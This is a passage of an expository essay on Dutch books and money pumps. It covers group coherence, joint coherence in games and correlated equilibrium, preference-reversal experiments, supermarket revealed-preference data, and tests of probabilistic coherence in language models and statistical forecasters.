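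A person's earlier and later selves can be exploited together when neither defers to the other. Bradley imagines someone who goes through a conversion, such as a religious one, and then draws different conclusions from the same evidence. Even if both selves know about both bets, each accepts its own because it thinks the other is mistaken. Bradley calls this incoherence over time but doesn't think it is always irrational. It suggests that a past self differs from a spouse, because people usually agree with their past selves about which of them had the better evidence, whereas a husband and wife may each think the other is wrong.

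Easwaran and Stern argue that disagreeing with a spouse can be a fault. They quote the philosopher Darrell Rowbottom, who discusses large investments with his wife before making them and thinks it would be irrational for a couple to keep losing joint money when they could talk. Easwaran and Stern think people are under pressure to have coherent credences as a group when they value the same thing and can coordinate.

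Christensen and his wife can disagree about rain without any harm until they go into the shop to buy tonight's dinner. If she expects sun and buys a picnic while he expects rain and buys a roast, they will waste one of the two meals. They could have avoided the waste by talking first and buying pasta.

Both conditions matter. Easwaran and Stern imagine two politicians in the same party. The first has a credence of 2/3 that the stock market will rise, and the second has a credence of 1/3. The first does something that gains the party a point in the polls if the market rises and costs it two if the market falls. The second does something that gains a point if the market falls and costs two if it rises, so the party loses a point either way. The two should have talked to each other. But if the second politician belonged to a rival party, she might be delighted with the result. And if she were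 a donor whom the law barred from discussing strategy with the first, neither would be to blame.

A person's earlier and later selves usually share goals and can coordinate through memory and intention, so disagreeing with one's past self is usually worse than disagreeing with a spouse. But after a conversion like Saul's on the road to Damascus, someone may reasonably see his earlier self as a competitor.

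Easwaran and Stern argue that people planning together have to agree on more than what to buy. They don't know what choices each will face later, so they have to agree on which risks are worth taking, and a shared credence gives them a way to do so. When only money is at stake, though, they may not need a shared credence. Ruth and Karl, for example, can agree on a price and keep their own opinions.

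Even without bets, the couple's disagreement can hurt them if they care about their total accuracy. Ruth's credence that the train will be late is 0.7 and Karl's is 0.4, so their combined Brier penalty is 0.45 if it is late and 0.65 if it isn't. If both moved to 0.55, the total would be 0.045 lower either way. But in an example from Easwaran and Stern, two rival fossil hunters in the 19th-century "Bone Wars" disagree about which end of a skeleton the head belongs on. Neither cares how accurate the other is, so neither has a reason to compromise.

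### An observer at the game

All the bets so far have been about events outside the players' control. Nau and McCardle extended de Finetti's idea to games, where each player's outcome depends on what the others do.

They start from the idea that a player who chooses one move over another shows that she prefers its payoffs, given what she expects the others to do. She should therefore accept a small side bet that pays her the difference. Suppose Ruth can play *j* or *k*. The bet takes effect only if she plays *j*, and it gives her the payoff from *j* against Karl's actual move, minus what *k* would have paid.

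An outside observer bets against all the players and decides how much of each side bet to take. Nau and McCardle imagine him sealing these decisions in envelopes, one for each move a player might make. After the game, each player opens the envelope for the move she made and settles the bets. The observer has to fill the envelopes before play, so he doesn't need to know anything about the players' plans.

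Nau (2011), in *Imprecise Probabilities in Non-cooperative Games*, explains why the bets depend on the player's own move. Ruth might reveal too much about her beliefs if she offered to bet on Karl's move unconditionally, and nobody would want to take the other side if she offered to bet on her own.

The prisoner's dilemma shows how consistent players can be exploited together. Ruth and Karl each choose whether to cooperate or defect, without seeing the other's choice. They get $2 each if both cooperate and $1 each if both defect. If only one cooperates, that player gets nothing and the other gets $3. So if Ruth cooperates, Karl does better by defecting, because he gets $3 instead of $2.

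| Karl | She gets | Defecting would have paid | Her side bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates | $2 | $3 | −$1 |
| Defects | $0 | $1 | −$1 |

If Ruth cooperates, her side bet loses a dollar whatever Karl does, and the same is true of Karl's bet if he cooperates. An observer who takes the other side of both bets collects $2 if both players cooperate, $1 if only one does, and nothing if both defect. He can't lose, and he wins unless both players defect.

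Players exploited this way can do as well as players who can't be exploited, or better. If Ruth and Karl cooperate and each pays the observer a dollar, they are left with $1 each, the same as if they had both defected. If he takes only half of each bet, they keep $1.50 each, which is more than they would have had by defecting.

Nau points out that the side bets show how a player's payoff depends on her own move, but not how it depends on anyone else's, and the benefits of cooperation come from the moves of others. In the version of the dilemma in *Coherent Cooperation* (Nau 2006), the payoffs are 5, 4, 1 and 0. Mutual cooperation is now worth 3 more to each player than mutual defection, instead of 1 more, but the side bets are the same.

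A cooperator might also refuse the side bet. If Ruth thinks Karl will probably do whatever she does, she compares the $2 she gets with the $1 each would get if both defected, not with the $3 she would have got by defecting while he cooperated. Nau and McCardle rule this out by assuming that Karl's move stays fixed when Ruth changes hers. Frahm (2018), in *A Note on Bayesian Rationality and Correlated Equilibrium*, argues that players can choose independently only if they are uncertain about each other's strategies, and that distinguishing certainty from uncertainty can explain both cooperation and defection in the dilemma.

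### Betting on each other's mistakes

In the prisoner's dilemma, the observer can make money from either cooperator alone. Nau and McCardle also give games in which he has to bet with both players. In the first game, Ruth chooses Top or Bottom and Karl chooses Left or Right. Ruth's payoff comes first in each pair.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 2, 2 | 1, 1 |
| **Bottom** | 1, 1 | 0, 2 |

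Top always pays Ruth $1 more than Bottom. Karl does better with Right only if Ruth plays Bottom, so by choosing Right he is betting that she will make a mistake. His side bet for playing Right instead of Left loses $1 if she plays Top and wins $1 if she plays Bottom, so the observer can't be sure of making money from this bet alone. But the observer can also take two of Ruth's side bets for playing Bottom instead of Top.

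| Moves | From Ruth | From Karl | Observer's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top, Left | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Top, Right | $0 | +$1 | +$1 |
| Bottom, Left | +$2 | $0 | +$2 |
| Bottom, Right | +$2 | −$1 | +$1 |

If Karl is right about Ruth, her losses more than cover his winnings.

In the second game, which comes from the economist Douglas Bernheim, nobody has to expect a blunder.

| | Left | Centre | Right |
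|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 0, 7 | 2, 5 | 7, 0 |
| **Middle** | 5, 2 | 3, 3 | 5, 2 |
| **Bottom** | 7, 0 | 2, 5 | 0, 7 |

Ruth should play Top if she expects Karl to play Right, and Bottom if she expects him to play Left. Karl should play Left if he expects Ruth to play Top, and Right if he expects her to play Bottom. Each of these moves makes sense to a player who thinks they have outguessed their opponent.

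The observer takes each side bet attached to those four moves once. If Ruth plays Top and Karl plays Left, he collects $12 from Ruth, pays Karl $9 and keeps $3. He also makes $3 at the other three corners of the table, and $1 if just one player chooses Middle or Centre. He breaks even only if Ruth plays Middle and Karl plays Centre.

This is much like when Ruth and Karl priced the train ticket at 70 and 40 cents. Ruth plays Top because she is confident that Karl will play Right, and Karl plays Left because he is confident that Ruth will play Top. The observer profits from the difference between their beliefs.

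Nau and McCardle call an outcome jointly coherent if the observer has no combination of side bets that wins in that outcome and never loses in any other. Such a combination differs from the sure gain used elsewhere, because the players can still prevent the observer from gaining by choosing a jointly coherent outcome. But if they will choose a jointly incoherent one, he is certain to win.

Because the observer must never lose, he can't simply exploit a player's regret after the fact. When Ruth plays rock against Karl's paper, she will wish she had played scissors. But the observer can't profit from this without risking a loss under another outcome, and all nine outcomes of rock-paper-scissors are jointly coherent.

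Every finite game has at least one jointly coherent outcome. Otherwise, whatever the players did, at least one of them should have done something else. Nau and McCardle's proof shows that each player can respond to any set of side bets by choosing her moves at random so that the bets cancel out on average. Suppose the observer in the prisoner's dilemma takes one of Ruth's bets for cooperating and two of her bets for defecting. He gains $1 if she cooperates and loses $2 if she defects. If she cooperates with probability 2/3, his average gain from her is zero, whatever Karl does. Since every player can do this at once, no set of bets can win for the observer in every outcome.

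### Correlated equilibrium

Nau and McCardle's main theorem is that an outcome is jointly coherent if and only if it has a positive probability in some correlated equilibrium. The game theorist Robert Aumann introduced correlated equilibrium in 1974. It can be pictured with a mediator who picks a combination of moves at random, using probabilities that everyone knows, and privately tells each player which move to make. The probabilities form a correlated equilibrium if no player can expect to gain by disobeying when the others obey.

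Nau illustrates it with this game:

| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 0, 0 | 2, 1 | 1, 2 |
| **Middle** | 1, 2 | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |
| **Bottom** | 2, 1 | 1, 2 | 0, 0 |

The mediator rolls a die to choose one of the six outcomes that pay something. If she tells Ruth to play Bottom, Ruth knows that Karl is equally likely to have been told Left or Centre. Bottom then pays Ruth $1.50 on average, compared with $1 for Top and 50 cents for Middle, so she obeys. Every other instruction is also worth obeying.

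In symbols, let π(*j*, *s*) be the probability that a player's instruction is *j* while the others' moves are *s*, and let *u* be her payoff. The probabilities form a correlated equilibrium if, for every player, every move *j* and every alternative *k*,

Σ π(*j*, *s*)[*u*(*j*, *s*) − *u*(*k*, *s*)] ≥ 0,

where the sum is over all the moves the others might make. The amount in square brackets is the side bet for playing *j* instead of *k*.

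In a correlated equilibrium, every side bet is worth at least zero to the player on average, so the observer's average gain can't be positive. If he never loses, he therefore can't win in any outcome with positive probability. This proves half of the theorem. The other half uses the same duality that guarantees that a list of prices either allows a Dutch book or comes from a set of probabilities. In the prisoner's dilemma, the bracket for cooperating is always −1, so every correlated equilibrium gives cooperation zero probability.

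A Nash equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium in which the players choose their moves independently. In the only Nash equilibrium of Nau's game, both players choose each move with probability 1/3. Each gets $1 on average, compared with $1.50 when the mediator rolls a die. There is also a one in nine chance that they play Top and Left and get nothing. That outcome is jointly coherent, so a group can pass the test and still do badly.

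Other games have jointly coherent outcomes that never occur in a Nash equilibrium. Nau and McCardle describe a similar game with larger payoffs and a fourth move for each player. In its only Nash equilibrium, both players choose the fourth move and get 7 each, but a mediator who rolls a die to choose among the other moves can get them 7.5 each on average.

Nau and McCardle see no good reason to insist that players' moves be independent. Game theorists usually assume that the players know the rules and know that everyone is rational. Players could hardly have learned this without communicating, so they could also have coordinated their moves. In a three-player game in the same paper, every Nash equilibrium pays each player 1. But if one player announces her move and tells the other two to choose privately between two particular pairs of moves, everyone gets 2. She needs only to think that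 each pair has at least a one in three chance of being chosen.

The players don't need a mediator or a die. They may intend to play one of several Nash equilibria without saying which, and the correlation may then exist "only in the eyes of the observer", as Nau and McCardle write.

### Players with private information

In many games, players know things their opponents don't. In *Joint Coherence in Games of Incomplete Information*, Nau (1992) extends the theory to these games by letting players reveal their probabilities and payoffs through the bets they accept. The side bets now depend on what a player knows as well as what she does. A used-car seller, for example, would accept one bet if she sells the car knowing it is sound and another if she sells it knowing it is faulty.

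The players also bet on outside events, so the problem with the two train prices applies here too. If Ruth and Karl post prices of 70 and 40 cents for the same ticket, the observer makes money from them before either has moved. To prevent this, they must post prices that could have come from a single set of starting probabilities, called a common prior.

The economist John Harsanyi assumed a common prior in his theory of such games. His solution, Bayesian equilibrium, is a Nash equilibrium in which each player's move can depend on her private information. Nau derives a version of it by ruling out arbitrage, and this version doesn't require the players' moves to be independent.

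When players dislike risk, *Arbitrage-Free Equilibria of Noncooperative Games* applies the common prior to their prices rather than their true beliefs, so only the prices have to match. Ruth and Karl could therefore meet the requirement by trading until both priced the ticket at 55 cents. Nau adds that risk-averse players accept less risky side bets, which usually leaves the observer fewer outcomes to exploit.

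### Who is at fault

When Ruth plays Top and Karl plays Left in Bernheim's game, Karl gets $7 from the game and $9 from the observer, so he guessed correctly and has nothing to regret. Ruth guessed wrong, but Top was the best move given her beliefs. The observer's $3 comes from the two of them together, and it would be hard to say which of them should have acted differently without knowing what evidence each had about the other.

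Nau and McCardle hold the players jointly responsible for the outcome. *Arbitrage and Rational Decisions* (Nau, 2025) describes avoiding arbitrage as a standard of "common knowledge of strategic rationality". Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. A group of rational players could therefore fall short of this standard, because they might not know that the others are rational.

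Some people also belong to groups with conflicting views. Easwaran and Stern imagine a chemist who is a Lutheran and leads a political party. If her laboratory, church and party disagree, she can't match her credences to all three without contradicting herself from one meeting to the next. At least one group will then be exposed to a loss, and Easwaran and Stern leave open how she should choose.

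In the 2008 blog post *Sleeping Beauty, Dutch Books and Newcomb's Problem*, Schwarz describes a case in which each of two players can foresee the loss but has no better choice. Each player receives a closed box. A fair coin that neither has seen determined whether both boxes contain $60 or both are empty. A player who opens a full box keeps the money, but each player must pay $40 for every empty box that either of them opens.

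A player gains $60 or loses $40 by opening her own box, so opening it is worth $10 on average, whatever her partner does. But if both open their boxes, each gains $60 or loses $80, an average loss of $10. As in the prisoner's dilemma, both would have done better by leaving their boxes shut.

Before they decide, each player can buy a ticket for $65 that pays $140 if the boxes are empty. The ticket is worth $70 on average, so it looks like a bargain. Two causal decision theorists will each buy a ticket and open their boxes.

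| Boxes | Her own box | Her partner's box | Ticket | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | +$60 | $0 | −$65 | −$5 |
| Empty | −$40 | −$40 | +$75 | −$5 |

Schwarz denies that either of the two causal decision theorists is irrational. If one of them leaves her box shut while her partner opens his, her average loss rises from $5 to $15. Two evidential decision theorists who were copies of each other would leave their boxes shut and gain $5 each on average, but Schwarz attributes this to their having better partners. A causal decision theorist paired with such an evidential decision theorist would gain $15 on average.

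Neither player's strategy is incoherent by itself under the definition used here. If her partner left his box shut, she would make $35 when the boxes were empty. The pair's combined strategy is incoherent because it loses $10 for certain and they could have avoided this by refusing the tickets and leaving both boxes shut. But neither player can choose that option alone.

The case is harder if she is certain that her partner is an exact copy of her. She then expects to lose $5 in every outcome she thinks possible. Refusing the ticket would avoid a certain loss but leave her with an average loss of $10, so buying it is like paying for insurance. The buyer in the Adversarial Offer did not have this justification, because she could have kept her money by refusing both offers.

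Schwarz uses the pair to defend a Sleeping Beauty who loses to Hitchcock's Dutch book. If the coin lands tails, her two awakenings are like the two players, and she controls only what she does today. A reader of the post objected that no rational person would accept bets that really lose money. Schwarz replied that if refusing were rational, Beauty would expect to refuse on the other day as well, and accepting today's bet would then look profitable.

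The comparison is less convincing for someone who could have made arrangements beforehand. Beauty can think about both awakenings on Sunday, and the two players might be able to meet before they receive their boxes. A promise to leave the boxes shut wouldn't be enough, because each would still gain $10 on average by breaking it. But they could sign a contract that made anyone who opened a box pay the other $11. If they could have signed one but didn't, they would be responsible for the $10 loss.

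## Tests with people and with language models

Ruth, Karl and the coffee drinker keep the prices and preferences their examples give them, but real people can notice that they are losing, change their answers or walk away. Since the 1960s, psychologists and economists have looked for ways to exploit people's choices, and researchers have recently tried the same with forecasting software.

### A student and two bets

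In May 1968 the psychologist Sarah Lichtenstein interviewed a college student after a gambling experiment. Part of the recording is online as Decision Research's *Interview Conducted by Dr. Sarah Lichtenstein*. The transcript by Lichtenstein and Slovic describes the two bets she and the student discussed, which had prizes in points.

| | Chance of winning | Prize | Loss otherwise | Average value | His latest price |
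|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet A | 11 in 36 | 1,600 | 150 | 385 | 550 |
| Bet B | 35 in 36 | 400 | 100 | 386 | 400 |

The student had chosen B over A three times. He had also priced each bet three times, always putting B at 400 points and A at 500 or more. Psychologists call this pattern preference reversal.

Lichtenstein proposed a money pump to a participant. She would sell him bet A for 550 points, swap it for bet B, which he preferred, and then buy B from him for 401 points. He agreed to each step, although he remarked before the last one that he was losing money. The trades would have left her with both bets and 149 of his points.

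She knew nothing about the bets that he didn't, since they could both see the odds. His answers had also been much the same each time, so she wasn't just exploiting a one-time mistake. But the trades took place only in conversation, and after one round he laughed and asked how many times they were going to do this. He might well have refused the next round if the points had been real.

He saw the problem but still didn't want to fix it. To be safe from exploitation, he would have had to price A at 399 points or less, and he said he wouldn't give it up for that. He also said he would be no happier playing A than B.

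### Slips and reversals

Many people answer as this student did. *The "Play-Out" Effect and Preference Reversals* (Berg, Dickhaut and Rietz, 2013) reprints the results of an experiment that Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic published in 1971. Each of the 1,038 observations compares one person's choice between a fairly safe bet and a long shot with the prices they put on the two bets.

| | Safe bet priced higher | Long shot priced higher |
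|---|---|---|
| Safe bet chosen | 88 | 441 |
| Long shot chosen | 32 | 477 |

The choice and the prices conflicted in 473 cases, or 46 per cent. In later versions of the experiment, the figure ranged from 22 to 54 per cent.

Perhaps people have consistent preferences and sometimes make careless mistakes. Berg and colleagues test this with a simple model. A fraction *q* of people really prefer the safe bet, and everyone slips at random, at one rate when choosing and at another when pricing. If *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* are the shares of observations in the four cells, reading across each row in turn, the model implies that

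*q*(1 − *q*) = (*ad* − *bc*) / (*a* + *d* − *b* − *c*).

For the 1971 results, the right side is about 0.29. But *q*(1 − *q*) is at most 0.25, so random slips can't produce this pattern exactly. Berg and colleagues find that the mismatch is too large to be due to chance.

The bets in that experiment were hypothetical. When the economists David Grether and Charles Plott paid their subjects according to how the bets turned out, 35 per cent of the answers still conflicted. This time the model fits, provided that about 12 per cent of people prefer the safe bet and slips affect about 32 per cent of choices and 8 per cent of prices. An opponent can profit from slips if he can hold people to the answers they have already given. He can't be sure of a profit before they answer, because he doesn't know who will slip.

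In *The causes of preference reversal*, Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman (1990) argue instead that people pay more attention to the size of the prize when they set a price than when they choose. If so, the student had two ways of judging a bet, like the woman who could either price a ticket or weigh its gains against its losses. Lichtenstein's pump worked by switching between the student's two ways of judging.

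### Subjects who lost money

In *The Subsidence of Preference Reversals in Simplified and Marketlike Experimental Settings* (Chu and Chu, 1990), the experimenters acted as the second player and took real money from subjects. According to *Preference Reversals and Disparities between Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept* (Loomes, Starmer and Sugden, 2007), subjects whose choices and prices conflicted had to make a cycle of losing trades. The subjects soon learned to give answers that the experimenters couldn't exploit, and did the same with new pairs of bets.

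The experimenters needed only the subjects' own answers and the odds, so the information condition seems to hold. The subjects also had a safe option, since they could have given consistent answers. But the rules turned whatever answers they gave into binding offers. Outside the laboratory, the same people could have refused the last trade, so the experiment exploited a set of answers more than a trading strategy.

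Later experiments suggest that people apply the lesson quite widely. Todd Cherry, Thomas Crocker and Jason Shogren found that subjects who went through a money pump became more consistent about hypothetical gambles, including ones where the prize was an experience such as seeing a grizzly bear. They mostly lowered their prices for the long shots. Cherry and Shogren then found similar effects when they only explained money pumps with made-up examples. In contrast, the student in 1968 was reluctant to change anything after hearing such an explanation.

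Loomes and colleagues doubt that we can learn much from this about ordinary markets. Obvious money pumps are rare in daily life outside confidence tricks, and people probably avoid those by following simple rules, such as ignoring offers from strangers. So few people will have stopped showing preference reversal because it lost them money.

People might still learn consistency from markets. *The preference reversal phenomenon* (Cox and Grether, 1996) reports on subjects who priced bets in repeated auctions. Reversals appeared in the first round and became less common later. Loomes and colleagues point out that this could happen even if nobody had learned to be consistent. In this kind of auction, the person who asks for the least sells at the second-lowest asking price, so the announced price is lower than most people's. If people then adjust their own prices towards it, they will lower their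 prices for long shots in particular, because they are less sure what a long shot is worth, and reversals will become rarer.

Loomes and colleagues ran repeated markets designed to avoid this problem, without any money pumps. They studied preference reversal and people's tendency to ask more to sell a thing than they would pay to buy it. The gap between buying and selling prices shrank with experience, but preference reversal did not. This counts against the idea that markets eliminate exploitable behaviour, because preference reversal is the mistake that cost Chu and Chu's subjects money, whereas nobody can exploit a person for asking more than they would pay.

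### Money pumps at the supermarket

Economists can also look for inconsistency in what people buy. Suppose coffee costs $3 a jar and cereal $2 a box, and a household buys three jars and two boxes for $13. The next month the prices swap, and it buys two jars and three boxes, again for $13. Each month, the other month's basket would have cost only $12. The household seems to prefer the first basket one month and the second the next.

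Echenique, Lee and Shum (2011), in *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations*, measure such conflicts by imagining a trader who buys each basket when it is cheap and sells it to the household when it is dear. If the household buys basket *x* at prices *p* and basket *x′* at prices *p′*, he makes

*p*·(*x* − *x′*) + *p′*·(*x′* − *x*),

where *p*·*x* is the cost of *x* at prices *p*. Here he makes $1 + $1 = $2, or 7.7 per cent of the $26 that the household spent. The percentage is the "money pump index".

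Echenique and colleagues applied it to the food purchases of 494 households at four grocery stores in a Midwestern American city. The records run from June 1991 to June 1993, divided into 26 four-week periods. In 395 households, at least one pair of periods conflicted as in the example. Searching for cycles of three or four periods added only one household. The typical index was about 6 per cent, or $12.80 for a household with the average food bill of $213 a month.

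Nobody actually took this money. Echenique and colleagues call the trader "a fictional character". A real trader would have had trouble making this profit, because he would have to know in the first month what coffee and cereal would cost in the second. He meets the information condition only if the household knows those prices too. The household also pays him no more than it would have paid the shop. It is $2 worse off only compared with buying each basket in the other month.

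Inaccurate price records may also explain some of the conflicts. Echenique and colleagues used shelf prices, but some shoppers had coupons. They tested whether pricing errors about as large as the coupon discounts could explain the conflicts, and found that they could explain all of them. The test is biased towards this result, as they acknowledge, but they had to reduce the assumed errors to a fifth of that size before about 5 per cent of the conflicts could not be explained this way. Lanier, Polisson and Quah (2024), in *Money Pumps and Bounded Rationality*, have since distinguished two kinds of money pump, each corresponding to a different standard of rational buying.

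When Echenique and colleagues simulated households that divided their spending at random, only three or four in 494 had any conflict, compared with almost 400 of the real households. They take this as a warning about using random spending as a benchmark, because it can look rational.

A household's tastes may also change from month to month. Echenique and colleagues looked for this in purchases of ice cream, which people buy mostly in summer. The average index was 1.5 per cent when they compared summer with winter and 2.2 per cent when they compared winter with spring, so seasonal tastes don't seem to be responsible. But they had only a record of purchases, not each household's rule for making them. A family that bought different things one month because it had guests may still have followed a consistent rule. And since nobody traded against these households, we can't tell from the records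 whether losing money would have changed their habits.

### Fifteen language models

Andrews and Sarkar gave language models a stock's returns for the past 60 trading days, usually without naming the company, and asked how likely various returns were on the next trading day. They divided the possible returns into four ranges and asked about each range and each combination of two or three ranges, for a total of 14 questions. They asked all 14 for each of 100 pairs of a stock and a date between August and December 2025. Then they used linear programming to find the largest guaranteed profit.

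They tested these 15 models:

- from OpenAI, GPT-OSS-120B, GPT-OSS-20B, and GPT-5.6 Luna, Sol and Terra
- from Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7, 4.8 and 5, Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Fable 5
- from other developers, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Llama-4 Maverick, Qwen3-235B-A22B, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Mistral Small 3.2

The average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.002 per unit staked for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2, or from a fifth of a cent to about 20 cents on each $1 ticket. A profit of 20 cents means that any coherent set of answers would differ from the model's by at least 20 percentage points in at least one answer.

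The models differed much less in accuracy than in coherence. Their average Brier scores, the squared-error penalty that de Finetti used, all fell between 0.197 and 0.216. Of the 105 pairs of models, 101 differed clearly in coherence but only 32 in accuracy. The more coherent models still tended to be more accurate.

Even GPT-OSS-120B, the most coherent model, allowed a guaranteed profit of at least 0.1 per cent of the stake on 48 of the 100 stock-days, and of at least 1 per cent on six. Andrews and Sarkar had picked it for closer study because it had seemed unusually coherent in earlier trials. They sent it about 95 per cent of their 365,100 queries, and it was the only model they used in their experiments with the wording of the questions.

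| Change to the question | Guaranteed profit |
|---|---|
| Adding how often past returns fell in each range | Lower |
| Telling the model to count past returns and adjust from there | Much higher |
| Naming the company | Slightly higher |
| Naming the company and adding a news headline | Much higher |
| Asking about an event and its opposite together | Lower |
| Asking about two less closely related events together | Higher |
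| Asking all 14 questions together | Almost zero |

Some of the changes that raised the profit gave the model useful information or sensible advice, but others were irrelevant. Andrews and Sarkar added short notes to the questions in which the person asking mentioned, for example, having had coffee that morning or having a phone battery at 70 per cent. Most of the notes made the answers less coherent. The worst were a gut feeling that the probability was around 70 per cent and a cheerful statement of optimism. Irrelevant details could raise the profit about tenfold.

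The guaranteed profit was also higher when the questions had more logical links between them. For example, if stock B has four possible results, the chance that stock A falls sharply should equal the sum of the chances that A falls sharply and B has each of those results. When Andrews and Sarkar chose questions that completed a sum like this, the guaranteed profit was about 0.001 higher than for the same number of questions that didn't. With two days in place of two stocks, the difference was about 0.002.

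Nobody could trade at the models' probabilities, so no second player took any money. The imaginary bettor meets the information condition, since he uses only the answers and the logical relations between the questions. However, he has the advantage of seeing all the answers together, while the model could not see its other answers because Andrews and Sarkar normally put each question in a separate session. In this respect the sessions are like Conitzer's twins, who share a bank account but wake separately.

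Whether the result applies to a strategy, rather than to one set of answers, is less clear. GPT-OSS-120B gave the same answer all five times to 95 per cent of the questions that Andrews and Sarkar repeated, so averaging its answers helped only a little. An opponent could predict most of its prices before asking for them, so for this model and these questions the answers come close to a fixed rule. Andrews and Sarkar asked the other 14 models each question once, so those results show only that one set of answers from each model was incoherent.

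The rule also depends on whether the questions are asked together or separately. When GPT-OSS-120B saw all 14 together, the remaining profit was about what rounding would produce. This fits Rabinowicz's view that a competent player is open to exploitation only when she decides on each offer separately. But people mostly ask chatbots one question at a time, and a model that gives incoherent answers in separate sessions would be easy to bet against if it had to honour them.

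All of these results come from forecasts of stock returns, and they don't show how the 15 models would do on other subjects or how later models would do on this one.

### Models that learn from new data

Reason and colleagues tested statistical forecasting models, not language models. They checked whether a model's present forecast matched the average of the forecasts it would make after updating on new data.

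To run the check, they drew imaginary new data from the model's own forecasts, updated the model and recorded how its forecast changed. After many repetitions, they divided the square of the average change by the variance of the changes. They called the result the incoherence ratio, which is zero for a coherent forecaster. The woman who charged 60 cents for a "late" ticket at night would charge either 70 or 30 in the morning, with equal chances. Her price falls by 10 cents on average, and each morning price is 20 cents from their average of 50, so her ratio is 10²/20², or 0.25.

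They also devised a test that works like a betting game. An imaginary bettor starts with $1 and bets in each round that the next change will be in the same direction as the average change so far. If the model is coherent, these bets are fair, and his chance of ever reaching $20 is at most 5 per cent. If he does reach $20, they count the model as incoherent.

On eight sets of real data, methods that update by exact conditional probability had ratios indistinguishable from zero, and the bettor never reached $20 against them. Some popular methods did badly. On the three sets where the task was to predict a number, the median ratio was 0.47 for nearest neighbours, which predicts from the most similar past cases, and 0.90 for CatBoost, which combines many decision trees. Even BART, another tree method, which is built on the laws of probability, had a median ratio of 0.71. It updates by a slow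 random search that often doesn't finish.

Accurate forecasting did not guarantee coherence either. Some version of TabPFN, a neural network for tables of data, made the best forecasts on seven of the eight data sets. But on all five sets that involved predicting a category, TabPFN's ratio was at least ten times that of a nearly coherent method whose forecasts were generally worse.

As with the language models, nobody bet real money, and the share of wealth that a second player could take is calculated. But the second player is equally informed by design, because the imaginary data come from the model's own forecasts. The test also covers a full strategy, because each model has a rule for what it will forecast after any new data. The second player can therefore work out the model's future prices in advance, as Lewis's bookie does.

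The incoherence also did harm without an opponent. Researchers often let a model choose which data to collect next by estimating how much each new observation would reduce its uncertainty. One formula measures this reduction from the model's present forecast, and another from the average of its expected future forecasts. The two formulas always give the same result for a coherent model.

Reason and colleagues tried both formulas on a model that used a common shortcut instead of exact updating. The model started with 25 observations and picked 100 more. With the first formula, it ended up with worse data than if it had picked at random. With the second, it did almost as well as a model that updated exactly.

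They then compared eight approximate models, mostly neural networks, on 1,000 artificial problems. The two formulas led to different choices of data in 26 to 80 per cent of decisions, depending on the model, and the first gave worse results on average. Models with a higher incoherence ratio had more distorted estimates of the value of new data. But the ratio didn't predict how much a changed decision would worsen the results, which depended on how accurate the model was to begin with. Two of the eight were about equally incoherent, but a difference between the formulas' choices worsened the results almost nine times as much for one as for the other.
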